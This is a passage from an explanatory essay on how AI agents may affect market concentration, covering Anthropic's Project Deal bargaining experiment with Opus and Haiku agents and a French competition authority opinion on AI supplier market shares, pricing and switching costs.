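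Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants did not know this. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

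In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Over all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are sizeable differences given an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

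A typical participant made five or six deals, so someone who switched from Haiku to Opus would have gained roughly $14 in a week from the better prices. This advantage is not yet concentration, because everyone began with the same budget, the market closed after a week, and nobody could use the gains to buy more stock.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but the group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

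If people cannot tell when their agent is doing badly, gaps between agents could last longer than the theory of imitation suggests. A courier can copy a rival's agent only if it knows its own is doing badly. A business that records every sale would probably find out sooner than someone who sells one bicycle, particularly if it tested two agents on similar jobs, so small sellers could keep a weak agent for longer.

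Unlike the trading records, Project Deal is direct evidence about language-model agents. But the participants were volunteers from one company selling things to colleagues, and that company had made both models. The gap may be much larger or smaller between current models, or when the other side is a professional seller.

### What the 84% measures

When many businesses rent the same agent, money may concentrate with its supplier. In *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the companies that supply AI agents. The authority reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. The opinion covers how the sector works and does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

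The authority attributes the figure to the research company Sensor Tower. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower puts the market shares at 46.4% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude. The three shares add up to 84.4%, so they are almost certainly the source of the French figure. They imply an HHI of at least 0.30.

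The shares count people who use AI assistants through apps and websites (Huang, 2026, *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower). They do not measure revenue, computing power or the number of jobs agents carry out. If a courier firm's agent calls a model through its API ten thousand times a day, those calls add nothing to the supplier's share. The shares are therefore evidence about consumer assistants, but provide little evidence about which companies' models run the agents that trade, set prices or bid for work.

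ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude ranks third by users but is not in the top three by time spent.

ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Claude's audience in May was about five and a half times as large as a year earlier, and its share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%. The three largest suppliers can thus have most of the users while the leader's share falls. Huang also describes how quickly people can switch, as when many American users removed ChatGPT and appeared to move to Claude after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War in 2026.

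The French opinion describes cumulative advantage among suppliers. A company with more users collects more data on their questions and their satisfaction with the answers, which helps it improve its agent and attract more users. But the Autorité de la concurrence does not find the direct network effects that helped social media companies grow. Unlike a social network, an assistant does not become more useful just because a user's friends have it too. Many people and firms also use several assistants at once, which makes it easier for a new supplier to find customers.

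### Easy to start, hard to grow

Cheap agents could reduce concentration among the businesses that rent them. A courier with one van cannot afford a dispatcher, a marketing department and somebody to negotiate fuel prices, but an agent might do part of each job for a small fee. Concentration could also fall among companies that sell specialised agents, because they no longer have to train a model. They can download an open-weight model or pay another company for access to its model. Amazon's cloud service alone offers more than 100 models. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to train models for all their own assistants, use some from other companies.

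Suppliers usually offer a basic model free and charge for stronger models and higher usage limits, so firms with equal access to the basic model may not have equal access to the best one. A fixed fee favours large firms, while a charge for each use lets small ones buy the same quality. Suppose a better agent earns a courier firm an extra $1 per delivery and costs an extra $500 a month. A firm with 2,000 deliveries a month gains $1,500, but one with 300 would lose $200, so it keeps the weaker agent. If the supplier instead charges 25 cents per delivery, both firms gain 75 cents on each one.

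Suppliers generally charge for API access by the amount of text a model processes, which is closer to a fee per delivery, so companies that build their own agents this way could compete on fairly equal terms. They still need data and skilled people to adapt the model to their business. The French authority points out that such data may be confidential or expensive to prepare, so a large courier with years of delivery records could get better results from the same model.

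Companies that rent models also depend on their suppliers, which can raise prices, change a model or withdraw it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its most advanced models, then lifted the restriction a few weeks later. A European courier whose agent relied on either model would have had to switch immediately. Using several suppliers reduces this risk. It also limits what each supplier can charge, since a customer with a working alternative will pay extra only for better quality.

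Companies that sell assistants to the public find it harder to grow than to enter the market. Google can install Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can put Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta can offer its assistant to WhatsApp's 3 billion users. A new company has to persuade people to look for its product. People who change assistants may also lose the history that made their old one useful, although Anthropic and Google now offer tools for importing some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both became large without a phone system or office software of their own, so these obstacles can be overcome.

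The French authority counts the cost of running agents as an obstacle for new companies, which have less money to pay for computing power. But this cost rises with every request, unlike the cost of training a model, which a large supplier can spread over more customers. As agents take on longer tasks that need more computation, running costs become a larger share of the total. This could weaken the advantage of size, unless large suppliers get much cheaper chips or electricity.

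A supplier's influence would grow further if its assistant also chose where people shop. At the time of the opinion, AI agents accounted for less than 5% of visits to online shops in France, but the authority says this could reach nearly 25% by 2030. An assistant typically shows only a few offers, so the rule that selects them could determine which shops survive. Online retailers told the authority they expected purchases to become concentrated among a few companies. These retailers have an interest in the outcome, and assistants that could complete purchases were not yet available in France.
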